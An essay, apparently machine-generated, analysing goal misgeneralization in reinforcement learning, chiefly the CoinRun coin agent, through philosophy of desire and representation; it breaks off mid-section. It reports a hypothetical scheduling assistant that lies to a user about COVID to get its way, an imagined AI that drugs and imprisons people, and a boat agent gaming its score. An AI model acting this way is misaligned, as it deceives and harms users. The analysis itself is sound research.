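# Goal misgeneralization: misrepresenting the intended goal or accurately pursuing another

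## Goal misgeneralization and its two descriptions

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system behaves well during training but, in new conditions, competently pursues something its designers did not want. Most research on it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. There are two natural but conflicting descriptions of such a system. Its goal may have been about the right thing all along, and the system misrepresented that thing, or its goal may always have been about something else, which it pursued without error.

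The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it from the pixels on the screen. The player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin ends the attempt and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The test levels differed only in that the coin lay at a random accessible spot. The agent still coped well with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the training with different random seeds.

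Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy that completely ignored the coin would bump into it by accident. Their agent ran past the coin to the end of the level somewhat less often than such a policy would, so the coin may have weakly attracted it.

### Why training did not settle the matter

A reward function assigns a number to each thing that happens in the game. A policy is the rule, produced by training, that sets how likely the agent is to make each move given what is on the screen. Over many attempts, training adjusts the network towards policies that collect more reward on average across the training distribution, which is the range of levels the training program draws from. The network receives screens and makes moves, and the rewards that follow determine how its internal settings change, but it never receives a statement of the goal.

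In these levels the right-hand end is a proxy for the coin, a feature that goes along with the intended goal in training and can come apart from it later. Let R be the reward for touching the coin and R′ an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a condition under which a level θ cannot tell the two apart to the proxy's disadvantage:

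argmax_π V^R′(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ)

Here V^R(π; θ) is the total reward under R that policy π can expect to collect in level θ, with later rewards counting slightly less. The condition means that every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. CoinRun's training levels meet this condition because the coin is at the end of the level. If the coin is instead on a ledge halfway along, a policy that runs underneath it to the end gets no reward under R and the maximum under R′. Such a level is off-distribution, meaning that it differs systematically from the training levels. None of the rewards the agent received in training depended on what the agent would do in such a level.

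The policy that emerges must therefore depend not only on the reward but also on which patterns the network and training method tend to pick up sooner. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, because it relies on simpler features or offers more frequent reward. They add that the training levels must vary enough to teach robust skills, since an agent trained on too few levels tends to memorize sequences of moves that are useless in other levels.

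### Lost skills and faulty rewards

An agent that has only memorized its moves simply fails off-distribution, instead of competently doing the wrong thing. In slides on the CoinRun work, Langosco and colleagues show this kind of failure in the same game by changing the contrast of the image, which corrupts what the agent sees, so its capabilities no longer carry over. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the example of an agent whose view they flip.

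Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the example of a planning agent to explain why the difference matters. Suppose the agent uses one learned model to predict the outcomes of its actions and another to score those outcomes. Better predictions should make the agent less clumsy, but if the scoring model is biased, they can make matters worse, because the agent plans more effectively towards the wrong outcome. The distinction is less clear outside the laboratory. As Hadshar (2023) points out in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, a wrong goal may often come with a loss of capability.

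Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward misspecification, in which the reward itself fails to match what the designers want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the standard example, the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers trained an agent on the game's score, assuming it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players while repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. It did well on the reward it was trained on, whereas the coin agent does badly on its own training reward in the altered levels. Langosco and colleagues use this difference to distinguish the two failures.

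The reward in CoinRun was correct in the sense that the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in such cases as underspecified rather than incorrect, because it was correct for the levels it covered but did not cover others. A single system can have both problems if its reward is flawed and its behavior also departs from that reward off-distribution.

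### The published definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent achieves low reward off-distribution because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". They call the reward used in training the intended objective and the reward the agent appears to optimize the behavioral objective. These correspond to the intended goal of reaching the coin and the unintended goal of reaching the right-hand end. They chose the word "appears" deliberately. A footnote explains that by "goal" they mean goal-directed behaviour, and their formal definition uses a statistical comparison between goal-directed and undirected explanations of the agent's path.

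Shah and colleagues use a slightly different definition, which requires that the system be capable, in the new setting, of what the intended goal requires, but that its behaviour fit some other goal and not the intended one. The coin agent qualifies because an agent that can run and jump past every obstacle to the far wall has the skills to reach a coin on the way. They say explicitly that the system need not represent a goal internally, and they allow that more than one goal may fit the same behaviour. The definition therefore leaves open whether anything in the agent is about the coin, the end of the level, or neither.

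More recent definitions are more exact but do not close that gap. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) require that the agent choose optimally by the training objective on the training distributions. On the new distributions, it must choose optimally by some other objective and very badly by the original one. Their framework represents the agent's beliefs separately, as a causal model of the world that may differ from the true one, but the definition of goal misgeneralization does not use this model. An agent could therefore meet the definition whatever it believed about where the coin was.

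Ngo and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, but they add the idea of an internally represented goal. An agent has such a goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They consider it an important open question whether existing networks of the coin agent's type, which have no separate built-in model for planning, do anything like this.

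### What the agent's goal could be about

Every morning a woman walks to the corner where the bakery is. One night the bakery moves across the street, and the next morning she walks to the same corner. If she was heading for the bakery, the thought that guided her was about the bakery (the bakery was its content), and it misrepresented the bakery as being on the corner. If she just wanted a stroll to the corner, her thought was about the corner and was accurate. Her steps are the same either way, but she was wrong about the bakery, and failed by her own standard, only if the bakery was what she had in mind.

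On the misrepresentation reading of CoinRun, the agent's goal concerns the coin. In the altered levels, the agent mistakes the right-hand end for the coin, or for the place where the coin must be, so it fails by the standard of its own goal when it runs to the end. This reading leaves open whether the error is in the goal itself or in a belief that serves the goal, as the woman's error was.

On the accurate-pursuit reading, the agent's goal is to reach the right-hand end of the level. The agent represents that end correctly and reaches it, so it achieves its goal. Only the designers are mistaken, because they thought the agent's goal was to get the coin.

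There are two alternatives to both readings. One is that no fact decides between them, so even a complete account of the agent's training, its circuitry and its behaviour in every possible level would favour neither. This is a stronger claim than saying we don't know which reading is correct. Hadshar writes that nobody can currently show conclusively that the known examples involve a learned goal that matches the intended one in training and departs from it later, but better evidence might change that.

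The agent may also have no goal content at all. The network may turn screens into moves that happen to take the agent to the right, without representing the coin or the end of the level as something to reach. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for this by describing policies that behave "as if in pursuit of the proxy goal". Specialists disagree about whether AI systems have goals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, some respondents argued that AI systems lack true goals, and one traced the harm to human values imprinted on the model. Another accepted that a system might be a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together without understanding, but still described its unintended actions as the pursuit of a goal. That description doesn't settle whether the system has any goal content.

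Some evidence counts against treating off-distribution behaviour as noise. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over a hundred agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then placed the agents in mazes containing two objects, in pairings that training had never rewarded, and recorded which object each agent reached first. If an agent's choices are orderly, a single score for each object should predict them. The scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in about 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

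Brown and Young write about what agents "learn to value", and the agents' behavior is regular enough that some talk of preference is hard to avoid. But this regularity doesn't show which description is correct. For example, an agent trained on a red cross might now head for a black cross rather than a red ring. It may want crosses, or it may want the red cross and mistake the black one for it.

### How the wording slides

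Writers on the subject switch between the two descriptions, often within a page. Langosco and colleagues write in their abstract that the agent "pursues the wrong goal", which suggests that it accurately pursues something unintended. In their introduction they suggest that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in an unfamiliar spot. This describes misrepresentation, because an agent can fail to recognize the coin only if it was looking for the coin. In the caption to their picture of the experiment, they write that the agent's ability to solve levels generalizes while "its goal of collecting coins does not", as if the agent had that goal and then lost it. Later they write that it learned to "move right" rather than to move to the coin, which again suggests accurate pursuit of an unintended goal. These shifts don't undermine the experiment, because the paper defines goal misgeneralization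 in terms of behaviour.

The same drift appears in work for wider audiences. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that in goal misgeneralization a model may "draw incorrect general lessons from its training data", which implies that the model is mistaken about something, and they illustrate this with the coin example. In the report's glossary, the system learns a goal that is consistent with its training data and then generalizes incorrectly, which leaves it unclear whether the goal was wrong from the start or went wrong later. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) leans further towards describing the failure as the agent's error. It describes a system that comes "to generalise poorly about its goal", and a scheduling assistant that "misgeneralises what its goal is" when it keeps booking restaurants during a pandemic. But the same passage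 allows that the assistant might competently pursue a goal other than the intended one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* instead describes the agent as having learned a different goal, "go to the end of the level" in place of "collect the coin".

The prefix "mis" is also disputed. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, the alignment researcher Nate Soares describes two imaginary AIs that both make people happy during training. The first cares about happiness, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. The second never aimed at happiness, and a mixture of other drives happened to produce it. Soares thinks "misgeneralization" is misleading for both and worse for the second. He argues that primates that invent condoms are not misapplying a concept of genetic fitness, because they barely had one and were not guided by it.

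His second AI fits the accurate-pursuit reading fairly well. The first is harder to classify, because a "wrong concept of happiness" could be a mistaken idea of happiness or an accurate idea of something else. One commenter took the latter view, arguing that both AIs were pursuing a proxy that correlated with happiness in training, so there was no contrast between them.

In another reply, attributed to Steven Byrnes in the discussion, the standard for error is the programmer's intention rather than anything inside the machine. A programmer who wanted her software to do one thing and sees it do another says that it did something wrong, meaning wrong by her own plan. Another commenter applied this idea to the coin agent, treating the goal that misgeneralizes as one that observers ascribe to the agent to predict its behaviour. During training, observers could have predicted its behaviour equally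 well by ascribing to it the goal of reaching the coin, reaching the right side or gaining reward. Moving the coin showed that the first of these did not always predict what the agent would do. If "misgeneralization" means only this, an agent whose goal never concerned the coin can still misgeneralize.

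## What it would mean for a goal to misrepresent

The misrepresentation reading faces a puzzle, because a false belief misrepresents the world, but a goal can't be true or false. If the coin agent's goal is to reach the coin and it runs past, the goal is unfulfilled but doesn't seem inaccurate. Philosophers usually hold, as Farokhi Kakesh (2023) explains in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, that a desire relates a person to a proposition and is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated if it is not. Jamie's desire for a Persian rug is satisfied if and only if Jamie has a Persian rug. If Jamie never gets one, the desire is frustrated, but it contains no mistake to correct. The state of the world that would fulfil a goal is called its satisfaction condition, just as the state that would make a belief true is called its truth condition.

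### The shopper and the detective

The usual example of this difference between beliefs and goals comes from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose that one of these lists has "butter" on it, but the man has bought margarine. If it is the shopping list, Anscombe writes, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance", and it would be absurd for him to fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine". If it is the detective's list, the mistake is in the list, and the detective should make exactly that change.

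Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) explains that a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to change to match a desire. When a belief and the world disagree, the belief should change, but it would be wrong to change a desire simply because it is frustrated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, John Searle first applied the idea to beliefs and desires in 1975, whereas Anscombe's passage concerns two ways of knowing what happens, by recording it and by intentionally doing it.

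Philosophers also disagree about what "supposed to" means here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes two proposals. One is that beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires. The other is that the world tends to cause true beliefs, while desires tend to cause the world to become as desired. This second, causal proposal is easier to apply to a neural network because it requires no view about what the network ought to do. But it gives no account of error, which the misrepresentation reading requires.

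Some philosophers would reject the puzzle. On the evaluative view of desire, which Lauria and Deonna trace back at least to Aristotle, to desire something is to represent it as good. A desire for something worthless could then be inaccurate, much as a perception can be. Defenders of this view use Warren Quinn's example of a person who is disposed to switch on every radio she comes across, although she sees nothing good in it and isn't trying to hear music. Quinn's intuition is that she has no desire to switch them on.

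The coin agent looks more like the person with the radios than like someone who finds the right-hand end attractive, because nothing in its behaviour shows that it evaluates that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire also raises a general worry about the evaluative view. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, yet they don't seem to represent anything as good. If rats can want things without evaluating them, the coin agent could have a goal without evaluating anything, and the puzzle about goals would remain unsolved.

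### A list that someone has copied

A single list can have both of the uses that Anscombe's example divides between two lists. Suppose a household keeps a list on the fridge with "butter" on it, and the shopper copies it onto a card but writes "margarine" by mistake. He buys margarine, so his purchases match the card. But he also relies on the card as a record of what the household wanted, and as a record it is wrong. He should now change the word on the card, which would have been absurd in Anscombe's case.

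Suppose another shopper lives alone, likes margarine and writes "margarine" on an identical card. He also buys margarine, and his card contains no error. His sister may think he should have bought butter, but she can't say he copied her wishes wrongly, because he never copied them. The cards differ only in where they came from and how the shoppers use them.

One way for a goal to misrepresent is to be a mistaken record, like the copied card. If the coin agent's goal is like that, it guides the agent to the right-hand end and also wrongly records what the designers wanted. But if the goal is like the card of the man who lives alone, it isn't a mistaken record of anything, though the designers may dislike it.

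Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who explains content through biological function, argues in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) that states with both uses are common in nature. One of her examples is a hen's food call, which brings her chicks to food and does its job only if there is food where she is. The call therefore has a directive content, roughly "come here now and eat", and a descriptive content, "here's food now". The chicks don't need to form a belief about food and combine it with a desire to eat, since the call leads straight to action. If a hen calls where there is no food, the chicks may still come as the call directs, but its descriptive content is false.

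So a state that directs behaviour can also be false, but it doesn't follow that the coin agent's goal is a false record of the designers' wishes. The hen's call describes where food is, not what anyone wants for the chicks. A similar state in the coin agent might direct it to the right-hand end and describe that end as the place where reward is. In the altered levels the description would be wrong about the reward, but we would need a further argument to show that it was about the designers' wishes.

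This double character may also be too common to be informative. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that the core of teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on function, implies that all representations both describe and direct once Millikan's claim about simple representations is added. If this is right, every goal has a descriptive side, even a goal that is entirely accurate.

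### Ways for a goal to go wrong

The copied list is only one thing that "the goal misrepresents" could mean. More simply, the agent could have the right goal and a false belief. In Millikan's example, a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help someone stay dry in the proper way only if the umbrella is there. A person who goes to an empty closet has a sensible goal and bad information. The coin agent would be in the same position if it wanted the coin and believed that the coin was at the right-hand end. Strictly speaking, only the belief, not the goal, would misrepresent. Experiments can test for such a belief, for example by changing what the agent can find out. The belief would have to persist despite contrary evidence, though, because the agent can run right past a coin that is visible on the screen.

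The agent could also aim at the right thing but have a faulty conception of it. A visitor looking for the cathedral might think that a cathedral is whichever church has the tallest spire, and end up at the wrong church. Her goal is still about the cathedral, but she uses a bad test to find it. Similarly, the coin agent might aim at the coin but identify it as "the thing at the end of the level".

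It is difficult to say why this would be a faulty conception of the coin rather than a good conception of something else. The visitor's case is easy because she learned the word "cathedral" from other people and would turn round if someone pointed out her mistake. The coin agent has no such word, and nobody can tell it that it has the wrong object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Anscombe, she distinguished the material object of a perception, which is the thing actually there, from its intentional object, which is the thing under the perceiver's description of it. For example, someone may look at an ambiguous duck-rabbit picture and see only a picture of a duck. During training, the coin agent repeatedly reached a thing that was both a coin and at the right-hand end. If "at the end" was the only description that guided it, it is hard to see what made its goal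 about coins.

In some apparent cases of faulty conception, we may just have described the goal too loosely. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, argue that someone can want something without having a desire that every way of getting it would satisfy. Their character Millie wants to drink milk, but drinking spoiled milk would not satisfy any desire of hers. Likewise, "the agent wants the coin" might be a loose way of saying that it wants a coin at the right-hand end. A coin on a ledge would then not satisfy the agent's desire. The agent would have a narrower goal than its designers assumed, rather than a mistaken idea of coins.

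A goal might also be said to misrepresent when the state that guides the agent fails in its function. For Millikan, a thing's function is roughly what things of its type have done that explains why they keep being reproduced. A desire's function is to guide behaviour so as to bring about what would satisfy it. But she stresses that a thing may have a function it rarely or never performs. Most desires may go unsatisfied, and nobody can satisfy the desire to square the circle. This kind of failure can't be misrepresentation, because then every unsatisfied desire would be a mistake about the world.

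On Millikan's account, the systems that form desires also have the function of producing desires whose fulfilment would benefit the organism. If they produce a craving for a poisonous berry, they have failed to perform that function, but the craving is still for the berry, and eating one satisfies it. Suppose training gave some state in the coin agent the function of getting the agent to the coin, and in the altered levels that state takes the agent to the end instead. The state has failed to perform its function, but whether it is also *about* the coin depends on how function determines content.

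Finally, the goal may be partly a report. Ngo and colleagues describe a real system that comes close to this, a planning agent called PlaNet. It has a learned model that estimates the current state of its surroundings, another that predicts how its actions will change that state, and a reward model, written p(r_t | s_t), which gives the probability of receiving reward r_t at time t if the state is s_t. To choose its actions, the agent generates many possible sequences, predicts where each would lead, estimates the total reward along the way, and shifts towards the better ones. The reward model therefore both forecasts reward and determines which outcomes the agent plans to bring about.

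Suppose an agent like this is trained on CoinRun, and its reward model learns to forecast a reward of 10 at the right-hand end. In an altered level, the agent would plan its way to the end, expecting 10, and receive nothing. Its forecast would be false, even though it had guided the agent competently to the end. This closely resembles the miscopied card, except that the forecast is about reward rather than what the designers want. In CoinRun the two match because the reward is correct. The actual coin agent has no separate reward model for planning, so the example shows only that a goal can misrepresent in this way, not that the coin agent's goal does.

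If the agent simply has another goal, none of this applies. It may have accurate beliefs about the coin that are irrelevant to its goal.

### Three standards of error

An error is a failure to match some standard. The coin agent could be judged against three standards: what the designers intended, what the training process rewarded or selected for, and what the agent itself is trying to do.

Running past the coin fails the designers' standard, as does any product that doesn't do what its makers wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) mentions a computer's trackpad, whose function, in the sense of what its designer intended, is to move the cursor. A trackpad that stops working fails by that standard, but it doesn't misrepresent the cursor's position or anything else. Similarly, an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end, and does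 so, can fail its designers completely without misrepresenting anything.

The content of some things does depend on people's intentions. The ink on a shopping list is about butter because people use the word "butter" to mean butter. If the designers had assigned a meaning to some state in the network in the same way, their intentions might determine what it was about. But in CoinRun they chose a reward and let training adjust the network, without giving any of its internal states a meaning. Designers' intentions also can't explain how content arises in the first place. As the same entry points out, a theory that tries to explain this would be circular if it relied on functions that themselves depend on mental content, and an intention already has content.

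The reward used in training is a different standard. By this standard, the agent made no mistake in the training levels, and it does badly in the altered levels only if we extend the reward function to levels that training never used. Extending it seems harmless in CoinRun, where the rule "10 for touching the coin" applies just as well to a coin on a ledge, but in general this is less clear. In the comments on *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, one of the CoinRun researchers called it "generally sketchy" to extend the reward function beyond the training distribution. Another commenter argued that most training objectives make no sense outside the type of data they are defined on, so there is no such thing as perfect generalization from them.

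Even where the extension makes sense, a low reward does not show misrepresentation, since an agent can also get a low reward by falling into a pit. Teleosemantic theories propose that what a state was selected for determines what it is about. If they are right, training can provide a richer standard than reward, because training selects the agent's states.

The agent's own standard is the most demanding. Anscombe's shopper fails by his own standard when he means to buy butter and comes home with margarine. The coin agent would fail by its own standard if it was trying to reach the coin and made a mistake. But we can't apply this standard until we know what the agent was trying to do, so we can't use it to prove that the goal was about the coin.

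The table sets out which standard each description needs.

| Description of the coin agent | Standard by which it is in error |
|---|---|
| It wants the coin and falsely believes that the coin is at the right-hand end | Its own, because the false belief makes it miss what it wants |
| It wants the coin but has a faulty conception of it | Its own, if something besides the conception makes the goal about the coin |
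| A state whose function is to get it to the coin takes it to the end | The training process, if selection in training gave the state that function |
| Its goal is also a forecast of reward, and the forecast is false | The training process, which fitted the forecast to the reward |
| Its goal is also a report of what the designers want, and the report is false | The designers' intention, if something else makes the goal a report of it |
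| It wants to reach the right-hand end | The designers' intention and the extended reward, but not its own |

The designers' intention matters most when a goal reports what they want, but the intention alone doesn't make the goal a report. The shopper's card is a record of the household's wishes because he wrote it to record them, and those wishes determine whether it is correct. If the man who lives alone had the same household next door, with the same wishes, his card would still not be a mistaken record of them. Anyone who claims that the coin agent has misreported the designers' intention therefore has to show what makes its goal a report of that intention.

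### The dispute over "misgeneralization"

Nate Soares's objection to the word "misgeneralization" depends on which standard the "mis" refers to. He imagines two AIs that both tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen to their troubles during training. The first has the wrong concept of happiness. Once it becomes more capable, it locks each person in a separate, heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. The second AI's behaviour comes from a mixture of goals, including getting energy and memory. With greater capabilities and new surroundings, these goals no longer balance in a way that makes people happy, and the AI spends most of its resources on things that involve little happiness.

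Soares thinks the two problems need different solutions. Developers must make the AI's concept match the intended one even in extreme cases to solve the first, and must get the AI to care about one particular concept to solve the second. He complains that Ngo and colleagues mix the two together under the heading of goal misgeneralization. He grants that his list is incomplete and that one AI could have both problems.

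His distinction partly overlaps with the one between misrepresentation and accurate pursuit. The first AI might have a faulty conception of happiness, or an accurate conception of something else. The second has other goals. But how many goals an agent has is a separate question from whether they are accurate. The coin agent could have a single goal that was always about the right-hand end. The estimate by Langosco and colleagues suggests that the coin may also have attracted it weakly, in which case its behaviour might come from a mixture of that attraction and a strong pull to the right.

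Soares's evolutionary example is more useful for the question of standards. Natural selection favoured primates with high inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in spreading their genes through their own offspring and those of relatives. Soares rightly points out that the inventors of condoms were not misapplying a concept of fitness. Using a condom does badly by the standard of the process that shaped primates, but a couple who use one needn't be wrong about anything. So a system can fail the standard of its training process while accurately pursuing another goal.

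We can't tell from the example which description fits the coin agent, though. Primates couldn't observe inclusive genetic fitness, so they unsurprisingly didn't aim at it. The coin agent was trained on images of the game, and it touched a coin every time it earned a reward. It could have learned to represent the coin, but whether it did, and whether that representation guided it, are questions about the network.

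Several readers defended the word in the comments on *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. Steven Byrnes argued that "mis" refers to the programmer's intention. The commenter who debated this with him allowed that the word could work like "misbehave" rather than "misfire". A gun that misfires has failed to work as a gun, but a child who misbehaves may be doing exactly what she means to do, against her parents' wishes. This defence of the word succeeds, because the agent did depart from the designers' plan, but it also means that we can't infer from the word that the agent misrepresented anything. The same commenter still found the word unhelpful because it suggests that there is a natural, correct way to generalize. They tried out "malgeneralization" instead, but worried that people would take it to mean malicious generalization.

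Another defence is that the term concerns only the goal that observers ascribe to a system from its behaviour. This fits the published definitions and lets researchers use the term without settling what the agent's goal is about. But it attributes the mistake to the observers, which is odd, because it was their hypothesis about the agent's goal that failed when the coin moved.

The commenter who offered this defence compared the coin agent to an image classifier that is supposed to recognize huskies but has learned to recognize snow. But the classifier outputs a label, "husky" or "not a husky", and people have given those words a meaning. If it labels a husky on grass "not a husky", the label is false whatever the classifier has learned to detect. The coin agent outputs moves in a game, and a move such as a jump to the right isn't true or false.

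One of the CoinRun researchers objected to Soares's first case for a different reason. They argued that if an AI is rewarded for making people happy and does so with opiates, it is doing well on its training objective, so the fault is in the reward and the case is not goal misgeneralization. Whether this is right depends on the reward, which Soares doesn't specify. Drugging prisoners in their cells might earn a high reward if the reward is for measured contentment. But if it is for real happiness, and drugged prisoners aren't really happy, the AI does badly on its training objective and the objection fails.

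The remaining reply is that both AIs have the wrong goal. The commenter who saw both as pursuing a proxy for happiness called it "shmappiness" and thought that they differed only in which variety of it they pursued. Another thought that the difference between one clean goal and a "thousand shards of desire" was only a matter of degree. By the designers' standard this reply is correct, because neither AI has the goal they wanted. But the further conclusion that the first AI was never pursuing happiness follows only if an AI's concept, including all its errors, determines what the AI is pursuing. People who believed that whales were fish were still thinking about whales, and they were still hunting whales when they went whaling. To show that the first AI was pursuing something other than happiness, the first commenter would need to explain why its case is different.

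## Wrong goal or false belief

Watching the coin agent is usually not enough to establish what it was trying to do, because its actions depend on both its goals and its beliefs. An observer who attributes a different goal to the agent can usually explain the same action by also attributing a different belief.

### Gin and petrol

In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin. Williams finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, and more natural to say that he has no reason but thinks he has one. But if the man does drink it, Williams writes, whether his belief is true or false "cannot alter the form of the explanation". Either way, he drank it because he wanted gin and thought this was gin.

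Suppose that another man has an identical bottle, knows that it contains petrol, and wants to drink petrol to win a bet. He pours, mixes and swallows exactly as the first man does. The first man has an ordinary desire and a false belief, while the second has a terrible desire and a true belief.

Williams also says that we can describe the first man's desire in two ways. If he wants to drink gin, he is wrong to believe that drinking this stuff will satisfy his desire. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, he wants to only because he falsely believes it is gin. Drinking the petrol would satisfy his desire under the second description, but it wouldn't follow that he had ever wanted petrol. Similarly, the coin agent might have the goal of reaching the right-hand end only because it believes the coin is there. If so, evidence that it aims for the end wouldn't rule out that it also aims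 for the coin.

The two men would respond differently to being told the truth. Williams notes that someone who reflects may see that a belief is false, and so realize he has no reason to do what he thought he had reason to do. If a friend warns the two men about the petrol, the first will put his glass down, but the warning won't change what the second does, because he already knows.

### The coin in numbers

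Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, usually assumes that an agent picks the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose the path in a simplified CoinRun level forks, with one branch leading to the right-hand end and the other to a ledge. The coin is in one of these two places, and the agent has time to reach only one. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the coin being at the right-hand end.

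An agent that values only the coin, at 10, expects 10p from going right and 10(1 − p) from going to the ledge, so it goes right when p is above one half. If p is 0.9, it expects 9 from going right and 1 from the ledge, and it goes right. If p is 0.3, it expects 3 and 7, and it goes to the ledge. An agent that values only the end, at 10, expects 10 from going right and 0 from the ledge, so it goes right whatever p is.

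We can't tell which kind of agent we have by watching it go right, even a hundred times, if p stays above one half throughout. But if we can lower p to 0.3, the agent that values the coin will change direction, unlike the one that values the end.

An agent might also value both. If the coin is worth c to it and the end is worth e, going right is worth e + cp and the ledge is worth c(1 − p), so it goes right when

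p > 1/2 − e/(2c)

With c at 10 and e at 4, the threshold is 0.3. At p = 0.4, this agent goes right even though it thinks the coin is probably on the ledge and values the coin more than twice as much as the end. If e is greater than c, it always goes right.

Under this formula, different combinations of belief and goal can produce the same behavior. A single run to the right is equally consistent with an agent that cares only about the coin and has p at 0.6, one that cares somewhat about the end and has p at 0.4, and one that cares mostly about the end and is certain that the coin is on the ledge. If we knew the value of p at which an agent switched branches, we could work out how much it valued the end relative to the coin, but we never observe p directly.

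### Correcting the supposed belief

The example suggests a general test, which is to give the agent evidence that would correct the supposed false belief and see whether its behaviour changes. If the agent now goes to the coin, it probably wanted the coin and had been wrong about where the coin was. If it still goes to the right-hand end, a wrong goal becomes more likely, but how much more depends on whether the evidence changed the agent's belief.

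The altered CoinRun levels already contain such evidence, because the coin is visible on the screen. Shah and colleagues trained their own CoinRun agents and tested them in altered levels, once with the usual coin and once with an invisible one. The average reward was nearly identical, so they concluded that the agents had been hitting the coin by accident on the way to the end of the level. This is good evidence against the hypothesis that the agents wanted the coin and looked for it, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis that they wanted it and didn't recognize it in an unfamiliar place.

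The original agents had never needed to recognize the coin in training. Shah and colleagues trained other agents on levels in which the coin lay anywhere in the rightmost fifth, and those agents went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. So a network of this type can learn to find a coin by sight, but we can't infer that the original agents had learned to do so and were ignoring what they saw.

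Even an agent that recognizes the evidence may not find it strong enough to change course. Suppose that an agent values only the coin and starts 99 percent sure that it is at the right-hand end, which is reasonable if it was there in every training level. The agent then glimpses something on the ledge that is 20 times as likely to appear if the coin is there as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the end fall from 99:1 to 99:20, so p falls to about 0.83 and the agent still goes right. A second, independent glimpse of the same strength would bring the odds to 99:400 and p to about 0.20, and the agent would go to the ledge. An experimenter who stopped after one glimpse would wrongly conclude that the agent valued the end.

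The false belief may also concern something the agent can't see. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid where it gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it without a shield. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. It received the whole grid as input, so it could have detected that the monsters were gone. It may have come to value shields, but a person who behaved like this might simply expect more monsters to arrive, and showing them an empty grid wouldn't correct that expectation.

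The test has a more basic problem if the agent has no separate belief and goal states. It assumes that evidence can change something like p inside the agent while the agent's values stay the same. The network may only implement a rule such as "keep moving right and jump over whatever is in the way". No evidence about the coin would change that rule, but this wouldn't show that the agent valued the right-hand end. Victoria Krakovna, one of the researchers behind the shield experiment, raised this possibility in an interview that Hadshar quotes: "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic".

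An agent may ignore the evidence for many reasons, so it helps to vary the evidence about the other candidate goal too. For example, we could build levels where the agent has to double back to the left to reach the right-hand end. If it gets there while ignoring the coin, that suggests it is aiming for the end rather than moving right out of habit. But it might still want the coin and be convinced that the coin is always at the end.

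The case for a wrong goal is stronger if the agent uses evidence that would correct a false belief to pursue something else. In Shah and colleagues' version of the scheduling assistant that keeps booking restaurants during the pandemic, the user asks for a video call. The scheduler reminds her how much she has missed the curry at her usual restaurant, and when she says she doesn't want to get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. A false belief about what she wants can't explain this, because the scheduler is trying to change her mind. However, Shah and colleagues stipulate what the scheduler knows, which someone would have to establish for a real system.

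### Following a guide that is always wrong

The published demonstration closest to this test uses an agent that DeepMind had built for another purpose, learning from others in real time. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes the agent. It moves around a simulated three-dimensional landscape with obstacles and several coloured spheres, which it has to visit in a particular order. The program picks the order at random at the start of each episode and doesn't reveal it. The agent gains reward for entering the correct next sphere and loses reward for entering a wrong one.

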